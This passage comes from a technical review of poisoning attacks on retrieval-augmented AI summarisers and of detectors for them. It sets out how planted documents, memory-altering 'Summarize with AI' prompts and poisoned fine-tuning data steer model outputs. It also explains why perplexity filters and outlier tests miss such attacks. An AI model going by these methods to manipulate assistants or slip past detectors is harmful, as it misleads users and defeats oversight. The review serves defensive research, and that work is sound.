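All four attacks become much weaker as correct texts become easier to find, partly because the retriever returns fewer planted texts. Judging by the benchmark's retrieval scores, of the five texts the system passed to the model under PoisonedRAG, an average of about 4.8 were planted in the original collection, 2.4 in the middle one and one in the largest. So the 62% mostly reflects how a model behaves when it has almost nothing to read except the attacker's texts. It is little evidence of how well a model weighs conflicting sources, and a detector that looked for disagreement between documents would have found hardly any.

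The middle column is closer to a real conflict because planted texts made up about half of what the model read. PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer 11% of the time and the correct answer 65% of the time. The other 24% were neither, and some may have been refusals or muddled mixtures of the two answers. Even when the attack failed this way, the user didn't get the correct answer. Levi would label these cases as attacked, but Tan and colleagues would not.

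CorruptRAG-AK holds up better than the other attacks. Some of the same researchers designed it to get the most effect from each planted text when the attacker can add only a few. A defender therefore can't assume that a majority of sound documents will be enough to counter the planted ones.

Retrieving more documents does not necessarily make planted texts less effective. In the original collection, most attacks worked about equally well whether the system fetched five texts or thirty, because few correct texts existed and the extra ones were mostly irrelevant. Conversation does seem to help. When the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue, the planted texts matched it less closely and the attacks became less effective.

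The choice of model mattered less than the choice of documents. Across ten models, PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original collection ranged from 54% (GPT-4o) to 76% (Gemini). Success rates for planted instructions varied more between models, from 65% on Claude to between 83% and 94% on the other nine. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring instructions in documents. Whether they would resist false content is less clear, since a model that has only false documents on an unfamiliar subject has no good way to tell that they are false.

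One common defense is to discard texts with high perplexity, meaning texts that a language model finds improbable. This reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%, presumably because a language model wrote the planted content. Rewording the question made no difference. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system answers, cut the attack's success rate to 5% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%.

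Zhang and colleagues told the model to keep its answers as short as possible, so their results can't be used directly as rates for summaries. A short answer can name only one mountain, but a summary can name Everest and still create false balance by adding that some sources favour Fuji. The benchmark might not count that as a successful attack. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that summarisation was the most affected of three security-log tasks, and that most of the manipulated summaries contained no explicit false label.

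### One invented article

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested this on real assistants by publishing a false article on his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Germain recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write and that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) repeated its claims, while Anthropic's Claude did not.

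Germain's page was the only source on hot-dog-eating technology journalists, so the models had nothing to weigh it against. Hardly anyone had searched for the topic either, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes the search trend as a flat line. Without competition, the page met the first of PoisonedRAG's conditions almost automatically. It also met the second easily, because the models had presumably learned nothing in training that contradicted its claim.

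Germain's article did not conflict with any other document or with the models' memory, so a detector that looks for conflict would find none. A summary of the article would pass a faithfulness check, and ConflictScore and Balance would have nothing to compare because there is only one document. The remaining warning signs are outside the text. Only one page makes the claim, and its author benefits from it.

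A reader of ordinary search results could spot those signs. Germain told Scientific American that someone who visits his website and sees him named the champion may suspect he is biased. Some assistants provide links, but he says people click on them much less than they used to.

A later attempt did involve a conflict. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article that put her first, but the assistant she tried to fool still named Germain. By then his claim had also appeared in several blog posts and in his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. This was only one attempt, but Germain guesses that the extra coverage is the main reason he won. If he is right, the debunking helped spread the claim, which is plausible because an article debunking a claim closely matches the same questions as the claim itself.

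The same method has more serious uses. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC found similar tactics in information about medical supplements and retirement finance. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers an alleged fraud in which two people took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The FBI says one of them used poisoned AI Overviews to pose as a professional American football player. Few web pages exist about most private individuals, so an attacker who writes about one may face as little competition as Germain did.

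### Google's response

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. In May 2026 Google reworded its spam policies to define spam as including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. The change covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

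A rule against manipulation only helps if Google can detect the manipulation. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that Google has been slow to introduce systems that can enforce new spam rules at scale. A single false article on a personal website is also hard for a spam filter to catch, because it may look like any other blog post.

An experiment reported in October suggests that the gap remains, at least for subjects nobody has written about. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. This fits the benchmark's finding that planted texts are least effective when there are many correct ones to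 retrieve, although the topics may have differed in other ways.

### Instructions behind a button

Sometimes the documents are sound and the request contains the manipulation. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies were adding an instruction to that request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Its researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software for making these buttons helps explain how fast the practice spread.

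The instruction here is in the link, not in the page being summarised, so the assistant receives it as though the user had typed it. It is meant to change the assistant's memory, the notes some assistants keep between conversations, so the summary may be accurate and the harm would come weeks later. Microsoft imagines a user who asks for the day's top news and gets one outlet's version of every story, because the assistant has a note that this outlet is the most reliable.

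A detector that compares the source documents would find nothing wrong in that later conversation. All five news articles could be genuine, and the summary would still lean towards one of them. Finding the cause would also require inspecting the stored memories, which most assistants let users view and delete.

Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, so the success rate is unknown. It found that the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and reports that several manipulations that once worked on its own assistant, Copilot, no longer do. This is weaker evidence of harm than the BBC case, where the false claim appeared in the answers, but stronger evidence that ordinary companies are trying this.

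### Poisoned training data

Instead of planting documents, an attacker can corrupt the summariser itself. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies attackers who tamper with the pairs of documents and summaries that developers use to fine-tune a model (train it further for one task). The tampered summaries might reverse the sentiment of the original or change a key fact. A model trained on them distorts its summaries of clean documents, even with no trigger in the text, and still gets normal scores on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with reference summaries. Removing suspicious documents from the context therefore doesn't help. A defender who has the training data can look for pairs with an unusually large influence on the model, then partly reverse the training on those pairs, which restored up to 96% of the original behaviour. A defender who has only the finished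 model can make small changes to a document's opening sentences that preserve their meaning, and measure how much more often the summary leaves those sentences out. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to such changes as clean ones. The detectors in the following sections assume that the model has not been corrupted.

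## Testing a document set by summarising it and looking for outliers

If a planted document changes a summary, the summary should differ from those the model writes from sound documents. Levi bases a test on this idea. The defender has the model summarise several document sets believed to be clean and measures how much the summaries vary. If a new set's summary falls well outside that range, the defender treats the set as suspect.

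The test needs no examples of attacks. Detectors trained on labelled examples of planted documents usually catch only attacks similar to those in their training data, a problem Levi compares to one in network security. A detector trained only on clean summaries could, in principle, catch new kinds of attack.

### The procedure

The prompt is the same for every document set. It starts with "Summarize the following context documents", followed by the documents, and ends with "Consider every important aspect in your summary."

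For each clean set, the defender records up to three signals, depending on their access to the model: the summary's TokenSAR score, its embedding and the last-layer activations. Levi gets the embedding from a small free model that turns a text into 768 numbers. The summarising model computes a separate activation vector for every token. Levi doesn't specify how to get one vector for the whole summary, so anyone repeating the procedure has to choose a method, such as averaging.

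TokenSAR is a single number, so the defender just takes its mean and standard deviation over the clean sets. For embeddings and activations, the defender first finds the centre of the clean vectors and then each vector's distance from it:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i, \qquad d_i = \lVert v_i - c \rVert$$

Here $N$ is the number of clean sets, $v_i$ is the vector for set $i$, $c$ is the centre, and $d_i$ is the straight-line distance from $v_i$ to $c$. The defender then takes the mean and standard deviation of these distances.

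To test a new set, the defender runs the same prompt, records the same signals and measures how far the new vectors are from the existing centres. The defender flags a signal if its value is too many standard deviations from the clean mean. With ten clean sets and Levi's chosen error level, the limit should be about 2.18 standard deviations.

Suppose a defender has ten sets of sound pages about mountains. Their summaries have a mean TokenSAR of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the normal range is 0.156 to 0.244. The summaries' embeddings lie 0.30 from the centre on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the normal range is 0.235 to 0.365. A new set that includes the Fuji page produces a TokenSAR of 0.27 and a distance of 0.41. Both values are above their normal ranges, so both signals flag the set.

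Reducing each vector to a distance makes the test simple but loses information. Two summaries can be equally far from the centre in different directions. Replacing "Everest" with "Fuji" might move an embedding less than an ordinary change in the selection of reliable pages. The most important word in the summary would then be wrong, but the distance would look normal.

### Why the defender doesn't need the question

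The summary prompt doesn't need the target question because the summary covers everything important in the documents, which may include whatever the attacker wants to change.

Levi tested the method on questions from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset whose questions usually require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. A reader learns from one paragraph that the member was Andrew Wood, and from the other that Wood had been the lead singer of Malfunkshun. An attacker might plant a passage that names a different band. The passage can change the answer only if the model can read and use the false name, and a model that summarises the documents reads the same passage. That model might repeat the false name, leave the band out or hedge, and any of these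 would change the summary. TokenSAR would also rise if the model's probability were split between two names.

Levi explains the results similarly. With only a few planted documents, the signals may reflect contradictions between them and the sound ones, while with more, the summary itself becomes different enough to stand out. This is plausible, but the study doesn't report separate results for one, two and three planted documents, or quote any summaries that would confirm it.

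The explanation also assumes that the disputed detail is important enough to affect the summary. A summary of five short Wikipedia paragraphs can include nearly every fact, but a summary of five long reports might never mention Wood's former band. The embedding can also miss a detail that the summary includes. According to Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the page for the embedding model that Levi cites, the model by default cuts off any text after 384 word pieces, or roughly 300 English words. A false claim after that point would have no effect on the embedding. A defender can avoid this by embedding each paragraph separately.

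### The experiment

Levi used 100 HotpotQA questions and had Llama-3.1 8B write the summaries. For each question, the clean reference came from ten combinations of five sound documents. HotpotQA's standard format supplies ten paragraphs per question, two that contain the answer and eight distractors found by searching on the question's wording. Levi's combinations probably came from these ten. If every combination included both answer paragraphs, any two would share about three of their five documents. The clean summaries would then be quite similar, which would make a planted document easier to notice.

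Levi kept only the combinations from which Llama could answer the question correctly, as judged by another model, Mistral-7B, and dropped 11 questions that had too few combinations left. A real defender couldn't run this check without knowing the target question and its correct answer. The check probably made only a modest difference, though, because the final count of 2,496 attacked sets implies that about 94% of the combinations for the remaining 89 questions passed.

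The attacked sets were copies of the clean ones with the first one, two or three documents replaced by planted texts. The planted texts came from *PoisonedRAG*, which used GPT-4 to write passages of about 30 words supporting a chosen wrong answer. It tested each passage by giving it to a model as the only source, and had GPT-4 try again if the model didn't give the wrong answer. The passages are therefore short, direct and already known to be persuasive on their own.

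For comparison, Levi repeated the procedure but asked the model the target question instead of requesting a summary. This shows how much a defender would gain from knowing which question the attacker was targeting.

### What the detector caught

The table shows which signals flagged the 2,496 attacked sets under each prompt.

| Signals that raised an alarm | Summary prompt | Question prompt |
|---|---|---|
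| TokenSAR, embedding and activations | 1,912 | 1,928 |
| TokenSAR and embedding only | 60 | 60 |
| TokenSAR and activations only | 38 | 22 |
| None | 486 | 486 |

With either prompt, the detector flagged 2,010 sets (80.5%) and missed 486. These figures suggest that a defender can detect as many sets without knowing the question, which is the study's most useful result.

The 80.5% is less precise than the number of sets suggests, because the sets come from only 89 questions, and sets for the same question share documents and a clean reference. If results for the same question were perfectly correlated, the margin of error would be about ±8 percentage points.

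A bigger gap is that Levi didn't measure false positives, leaving that to a larger study with more clean sets. A detector that flagged four out of five sets at random, clean or not, would have nearly the same detection rate. The study therefore shows that attacked sets often fall outside the clean range, but not that new clean sets usually fall inside it.

TokenSAR flagged every set that either of the other signals flagged, so adding the embedding and the activations produced no extra detections. These counts don't support Levi's conclusion that no signal dominates the others and that they complement each other in some cases. Each extra signal is also another chance to flag a clean set by mistake.

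The other signals could still help confirm detections. In every detected case, at least one of them also flagged the set along with TokenSAR. A rule that required TokenSAR and at least one other signal would have caught the same 2,010 sets, and would probably raise fewer false alarms than one that accepted any single signal.

They also matter to defenders who can't get token probabilities, including users of most of the newest commercial models. With the summary prompt, the embedding alone flagged 1,972 sets (79.0%), only 38 fewer than TokenSAR. If the false positive rate proved acceptable, someone with only the text could run a test nearly as good as the model owner's.

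The two columns are suspiciously similar. TokenSAR flagged exactly 2,010 sets with both prompts, and the activations flagged 1,950 with both, even though a summary and a short answer are different texts with different token probabilities. Levi doesn't explain either match. Some questions may have had clean references so varied that nothing counted as an outlier under either prompt, or the code or the table may contain an error. A breakdown by question would help settle this. Until then, the finding that the two prompts work equally well is provisional.

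The counts don't support the abstract's suggestion that a summary might even work better than the question. The totals are the same, and only the embedding signal differs, flagging 16 fewer sets with the summary prompt.

### Why TokenSAR might rise

Levi chose TokenSAR partly because it had worked for detecting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026), which Levi co-wrote, measured TokenSAR over the first ten tokens of each reply. For Llama-3.1 8B, the typical score was 0.16 on harmless prompts and 1.22 on jailbreaks.

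Their explanation is that a model trained to refuse harmful requests becomes uncertain when a jailbreak pushes it to comply. The score fell for two of the eight models they tested. Vicuna, which has weak safety training, went from 0.19 to 0.16. Falcon3 went from 0.21 to 0.09, but none of the jailbreaks worked on it, so its low score mostly reflects refusals.

This explanation can't account for Levi's results, because a passage with the wrong name for a band contains no instruction to break a rule. TokenSAR would have to rise because the documents contradict each other, and it might not rise if all the documents were planted and made the same claims. The jailbreak results are a reason to try TokenSAR on planted documents, but only weak evidence that it works on them. They also suggest checking for unusually low scores as well as high ones, which Levi does.

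### Planted or merely different

An outlier test detects difference, and the attacked sets in this experiment differed from the clean ones in several ways besides containing false claims.

When planted texts replace three of the five documents, the set loses three sound documents, which may include one or both of the answer paragraphs. Losing an answer paragraph changes the summary by itself. The planted texts were also short passages on a single point, while the documents they replaced were the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A summary of two of these openings and three short passages could look unusual even if the passages were true.

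The missing control is to replace the same documents with short, accurate, newly written passages. If the detector flagged these control sets nearly as often as the sets with false claims, it would mostly be responding to the change of material. If it rarely flagged them, that would be good evidence that it responds to the false claims.

The planted texts' position probably also made them easier to detect. They always came first, and Llama-3.1 8B favours the first document, as the ContextConflict tests showed. An attacker's page that the retriever ranked fifth might have less effect on the summary and be harder to detect. Shuffling the documents in both the clean and the attacked sets would show how much position matters.

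Levi also didn't test honest disagreement between documents. In the mountain example, the older Everest page could make the model uncertain which of two heights to give and raise TokenSAR, just as the Fuji page might. So an alarm from this test is a reason to read the documents, but it isn't evidence that someone planted one.

The clean reference is also specific to a subject. The summary prompt doesn't contain the target question, but the experiment compared each set with clean sets for the same question. A defender who compared a summary about mountains with a reference about 1990s rock bands would get an outlier every time. A reference that mixed many subjects would avoid this, but its summaries would vary so much that a planted page might no longer stand out.

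The method is best suited to a collection whose subject stays the same while its documents change, such as a company's product manuals. The company could build a reference from manuals it has checked, then test each set that includes a new manual against that reference. An email assistant is a harder case, because the next message could be about anything.

### How far is too far

The limit comes from Grubbs' test, a standard method for deciding whether the most extreme value in a sample is an outlier. Levi prints the formula as

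$$G_{crit} = \frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{N-t^2}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve that allows for the uncertainty of small samples. The value of $t$ depends on $N$ and on the error level $\alpha$, which Levi sets at 0.1. For ten clean sets, $t$ is the value that the distribution with $N-2 = 8$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2N) = 0.005$. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution* gives this as 3.355, so $t^2$ is 11.26. The denominator is then 10 − 11.26 = −1.26, and a negative number has no real square root. The printed formula therefore gives no limit at all for the experiment it describes.

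The correct version is in NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

$$G_{crit} = \frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{N-2+t^2}}$$

With the same numbers, the fraction under the root is 11.26/19.26 = 0.585, and its square root is 0.765. Multiplying by 9/√10 = 2.846 gives 2.18. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the same formula gives 2.29 for ten values, which matches the table in LibreTexts' *Critical Values for Grubb’s Test*.

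The paper's second mistake is to give the normal range as the mean plus or minus $G_{crit}$, without multiplying $G_{crit}$ by the standard deviation. Under that formula, a TokenSAR score would raise an alarm only if it differed from the mean by more than 2. The typical scores that Rubenbauer and colleagues report run from 0.01 to 1.22, so almost no score would raise an alarm. Levi's detector flagged most of the attacked sets, so the code presumably used a working formula and both mistakes are probably only in the text. An implementation based on the paper's text would still need both corrections.

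Even the correct formula doesn't quite fit this use, because Grubbs' test includes the suspect value when calculating the mean and standard deviation, whereas Levi's procedure uses only the clean sets. In a NIST example, seven of eight measurements of a uranium isotope lie between 199 and 203, and the eighth is 245.57. That value is 37 standard deviations from the mean of the other seven, but only 2.47 from the mean of all eight, because including it inflates the standard deviation so much.

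Grubbs' test also allows for the fact that the most extreme of many values will look unusual by chance, so its limit rises with the sample size. NIST's *Grubbs Test*, a page from the manual for its Dataplot software, gives a limit of 2.85 at the 10% level in an example with 38 values. A defender who collected more clean sets and kept using this formula would therefore make the detector less sensitive, even though only one new value is ever suspect.

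The usual limit for testing one new value against a clean sample of $N$ is $t\sqrt{1+1/N}$ standard deviations, where $t$ is taken at $\alpha/2$ with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. At a 10% error level, this gives 1.833 × 1.049 = 1.92 for ten clean sets and about 1.71 for 38. Levi's limit of 2.18 is therefore slightly higher than its stated error level requires, and it would flag about 7% of clean sets if the signal were normally distributed.

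Embeddings and activations need another correction. Each of the ten clean reference vectors helps determine the centre and so pulls it closer. A new vector doesn't, so even a clean one tends to lie further out, by about 11% if the reference vectors are independent. Levi acknowledges that the distances depend on one another but doesn't adjust for it. A simple remedy is to measure each clean vector's distance from the centre of the other nine. Distances also need only an upper limit, since a summary very close to the centre is typical.

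All these limits assume that the clean values follow a roughly normal distribution. NIST warns that if they don't, the test may flag a value because the data aren't normal rather than because the value is an outlier. Ten values are too few to check this assumption properly.

### When the reference isn't clean

The method depends on sound reference sets, and a defender may not be sure that theirs are sound. They could instead summarise ten sets from the live collection and look for the odd one out, which can work if only one set contains a planted document.

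Suppose nine sets have TokenSAR scores between 0.18 and 0.22, averaging 0.20, and the tenth scores 0.50. The tenth is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of all ten, so Grubbs' test flags it. Now suppose the attacker's page is in two of the sets, and both score 0.50. The two high values raise the mean and widen the spread, so each is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. That is below the limit of 2.18, so the test flags neither.

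Statisticians call this masking. When there may be several outliers, NIST recommends other tests, such as the generalised extreme studentised deviate test, which needs only an upper limit on their number. But if most of the sets contain planted pages, those sets define what is normal, and an outlier test is more likely to flag the sets without planted pages.

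## Reading the model's output probabilities and wording

TokenSAR, one of the three signals in Levi's test, is one of several scores for how certain a model was about what it wrote. A defender can compute these scores from the text alone, or from the text and its token probabilities, without access to activations. But researchers disagree about whether a planted document makes a model more or less certain, and a detector built to detect the wrong change will miss the attack.

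### Scores from a single summary

If a model writes three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their mean is 0.73. *CoT-UQ* (2025) also describes using the minimum, here 0.5, which is low whenever any one token has a low probability.

Perplexity starts from each token's improbability, $-\ln P$, which is 0 for a token the model was sure of and rises as the probability falls:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)\right)$$

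The three tokens have negative log probabilities (natural log) of 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223. These average 0.34, which gives a perplexity of 1.41. A perplexity of 2 would mean that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Some defences apply this formula to the source documents instead, on the theory that planted text reads oddly. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for example, splits each document in two and looks for a large difference between the halves. But when Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, set a perplexity limit that should flag about 1% of clean documents, it missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages.

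Perplexity uses only the probability of the token the model chose. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens it could have chosen:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If the model gives Everest 0.93, Fuji 0.05 and some other word 0.02, the entropy is 0.43 bits. If it gives them 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, the entropy is 1.12 bits. Swapping Everest and Fuji in the first case leaves the entropy at 0.43, because the formula ignores which word has which probability. All the scores in this family share that limit. They measure how firm a choice was, and a model can choose Fuji firmly.

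Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, designed TokenSAR because words with little meaning, such as "of", often account for most of a sentence's improbability. The method deletes each token in turn and uses a small second model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original, from 0 to 1. The less similar it is, the more important the token:

$$R_i = 1 - g(y,\, y \setminus y_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}, \qquad \text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_i w_i \ln P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)$$

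Here $g$ is the similarity, $y \setminus y_i$ is the text without token $i$, and $w_i$ is the token's share of the total importance. If the three tokens above have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, TokenSAR is 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.8 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.223 = 0.59. This is higher than the unweighted mean of 0.34 because the most important token is also the least probable. If the first token had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, TokenSAR would be 0.18.

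The weighting helps less than this example suggests. Duan and colleagues tested how well different scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Across four chat models and two question sets, TokenSAR had a mean AUC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for adding up the improbabilities and 0.644 for averaging them. The average is the fairer comparison for summaries, because a sum grows with length. When Rubenbauer and colleagues used Llama-3.1 8B to detect jailbreaks, TokenSAR and the unweighted average both caught 98% of them, but 62% of TokenSAR's alarms were correct, compared with 54% for the average. On Llama 2, the two scores did equally well.

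Long summaries can also hide a change in one word's probability. In a summary of 200 tokens, the average weight is 0.005. Suppose "Everest" has five times that weight, and a planted page lowers its probability from 0.99 to 0.5. TokenSAR then rises by 0.025 × 0.683, or about 0.017. In the example from the previous section, the clean summaries had a standard deviation of 0.02 and the alarm required a rise of 0.044, so the detector would miss the planted page. A defender could score each sentence separately and use the highest score, as long as they did the same for the clean reference.

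Rubenbauer and colleagues scored only the first ten tokens, which reduces computation and works well for jailbreaks because a model usually starts to comply or refuse in its first few words. This approach would work poorly for summaries, since the first ten tokens often only introduce the subject.

### Scores from repeated samples

Sampling works even with closed models that return no token probabilities. The defender runs the same prompt several times, letting the model vary its choice of tokens, and compares the results. A simple measure of agreement is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of outputs:

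$$A = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

where $K$ is the number of outputs and $v_i$ is the embedding of output $i$. Ten outputs make 45 pairs.

Semantic entropy groups the outputs by meaning instead. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes, the model answers five times. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares $p_c$:

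$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, so "Everest" and "It's Mount Everest" belong to one group. Five answers of Everest give a semantic entropy of 0, four of Everest and one of Fuji give 0.50, and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers using embeddings instead of entailment checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces sampling by stopping once the estimate is good enough.

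This works better for short answers than for summaries. Two accurate summaries of the same five pages rarely follow from each other, because each includes details the other leaves out. Five summaries could therefore form five groups and score the maximum of 1.61 even if nobody planted a page. The entailment models may also make mistakes on longer text. Duan and colleagues checked the models' judgements by hand for sentences that averaged more than 20 tokens, and found about 36.7% of the judgements unsatisfactory.

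*SeSE* (2025) describes the usual way to score a long text: split it into single claims, write several questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions. Each claim's score is the semantic entropy of the new answers, averaged over its questions. To test source documents, the defender would have to include them with every question, or the model would answer only from memory. A summary with 20 claims, three questions per claim and five answers per question needs 300 extra answers. *AGSC* (2026) also scores a long text in small units, but combines the scores into one weighted average, which could hide a single doubtful claim.

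| Signal | What the defender needs | Extra work for each summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or minimum probability, perplexity | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | Almost none |
| Entropy | Probabilities of all possible tokens | Almost none |
| TokenSAR | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | One similarity comparison per token |
| Agreement between samples | Text | $K-1$ more summaries and $K$ embeddings |
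| Semantic entropy by claim | Text | Often hundreds of short answers, plus entailment checks |
| Embedding distance | Text and a clean reference | One embedding |

Repeated sampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the scores overlapped so much that the AUC was only 0.58. A planted page would have the same effect as a misconception if it led the model to give the same false answer every time.

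### Do planted documents make a model more or less certain?

Levi explains the TokenSAR alarms by greater uncertainty, caused by contradictions between the planted documents and the sound ones.

By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that planted documents made a model more confident. They had Llama-3.1 8B answer questions from 2Wiki, a dataset whose questions require combining several Wikipedia articles, and replaced two of the five retrieved documents with planted ones. The mean token probability rose and varied less from case to case. When the model answered each question ten times, its answers were also more alike than with clean documents. Ren and colleagues call this "blind confidence" and conclude that it makes detectors based on uncertainty ineffective.

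The two studies are otherwise similar. Both used Llama-3.1 8B, questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and the PoisonedRAG method, so it would be surprising if their attacks had opposite effects.

The document sets that Levi's outlier test flagged may not have produced greater uncertainty. The test flags TokenSAR scores that are unusually high or unusually low, and the paper doesn't report how many of each it found. Levi interprets the alarms as greater uncertainty, but the paper doesn't report a measurement that shows this. Many of the 2,010 flagged sets could have had lower scores than the clean ones, which would fit what Ren and colleagues found.

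Falling scores can explain Levi's alarms only for questions where the clean summaries had scores similar to one another, because TokenSAR can't be negative. If the clean scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the test flags anything below 0.156. If they average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lower limit is −0.009, and no score can fall far enough to raise an alarm.

Ren and colleagues also used a different score, which might matter. Suppose a clean answer has token probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and an attacked one has 0.99, 0.6 and 0.99, with the middle token carrying 80% of the importance. The mean probability rises from 0.83 to 0.86, which makes the model look more certain, but TokenSAR also rises, from 0.13 to 0.41, which makes the model look less certain. Nobody has checked whether this happens in practice, and the difference in scores wouldn't explain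 why the ten answers became more alike.

### It depends on the comparison

The best-supported explanation is that the two studies compared attacked sets with different kinds of clean set. *When Evidence Conflicts* shows how much the choice of clean set can affect the result. It gave six models yes-or-no health questions with a correct document, an incorrect one or both, and recorded the probability of the chosen answer. Adding an incorrect document to a correct one lowered this probability in every model, by an average of 4.8 percentage points with the correct document first and 6.0 with the incorrect one first. Adding a correct document to an incorrect one created the same conflict, but the probability rose in some models and fell in others, and the average hardly changed.

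Conflict lowers certainty compared with documents that clearly give the right answer. Levi's clean sets were of this kind, because Levi kept only those from which the model could answer correctly. Ren and colleagues describe no such check. When a question needs two articles, a search may find only one, leaving the model to guess the rest. A planted text that states an answer outright removes the need to guess, so it could raise the model's certainty even though the answer is wrong.

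Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that almost any added text can lower a model's measured uncertainty. They had Llama 2 answer each question ten times and averaged the improbability of the answers. The average was 1.29 with no document, 1.11 with an irrelevant one and 0.34 with a relevant one. When retrieved documents turned a correct answer into a wrong one, their version of semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55, whereas a useful warning signal would have risen. But when an irrelevant document left the answer unchanged, uncertainty mostly rose slightly.

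This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but neither study used planted documents. A direct test would repeat Ren and colleagues' experiment using only the clean sets that contain the answer.

The choice of which tokens to measure can also change the result. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) measured entropy only at the words that carry the answer, before and after adding a document. It rose when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training and fell when the document agreed, although in some tests the rise was small. The paper defines the difference as confidence gain:

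$$CG = H\bigl(p(x \mid X_q)\bigr) - H\bigl(p(x \mid X_r + X_q)\bigr)$$

where $X_q$ is the question and $X_r$ the retrieved text. If the entropy at "Everest" goes from 0.43 to 1.12 bits when the Fuji page is added, the gain is −0.69, and a negative gain indicates a possible conflict. The method needs a second calculation without the documents. That makes sense for a question but not for a whole summary, which the model couldn't write without them.

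Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, seem to contradict this. They rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to contain plausible falsehoods, and had three models answer each question 15 times. The models often got nearly all 15 answers to a question wrong, yet their uncertainty stayed low. But the comparison used the most confident tokens in each answer, so it could miss uncertainty about the crucial name.

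### Untested explanations

The number of planted documents may affect the model's uncertainty. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the false passage replaced the true one, so it could conflict only with the model's own memory. Uncertainty might therefore be greatest when the documents are evenly split and fall as planted ones outnumber the others. If a model chose Fuji as often as its documents did, the entropy would be 0.72 bits with one Fuji page in five, 0.97 with two or three, and 0 with five. Nobody has published such a curve for planted documents. The number of planted documents also couldn't explain the whole disagreement, since both studies included sets with two out of five planted.

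The planted texts also differed in length. Kumar and Sahaym found that the planted texts in the data Ren and colleagues used were 119 to 162 words long, while every clean one was 100. Two planted texts therefore made up nearly half of the words the model read. PoisonedRAG's original passages, which Levi used, are only about 30 words each. A longer text can repeat and elaborate its claim, which might make the model more certain.

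The planted passages might also raise the model's confidence because they are more direct. To answer the question about Mother Love Bone, the model has to combine two accurate paragraphs. A planted passage can name a band outright, and copying a name may be easier than working it out. A control using true passages that are equally long and direct would show how much of the extra confidence is related to deception.

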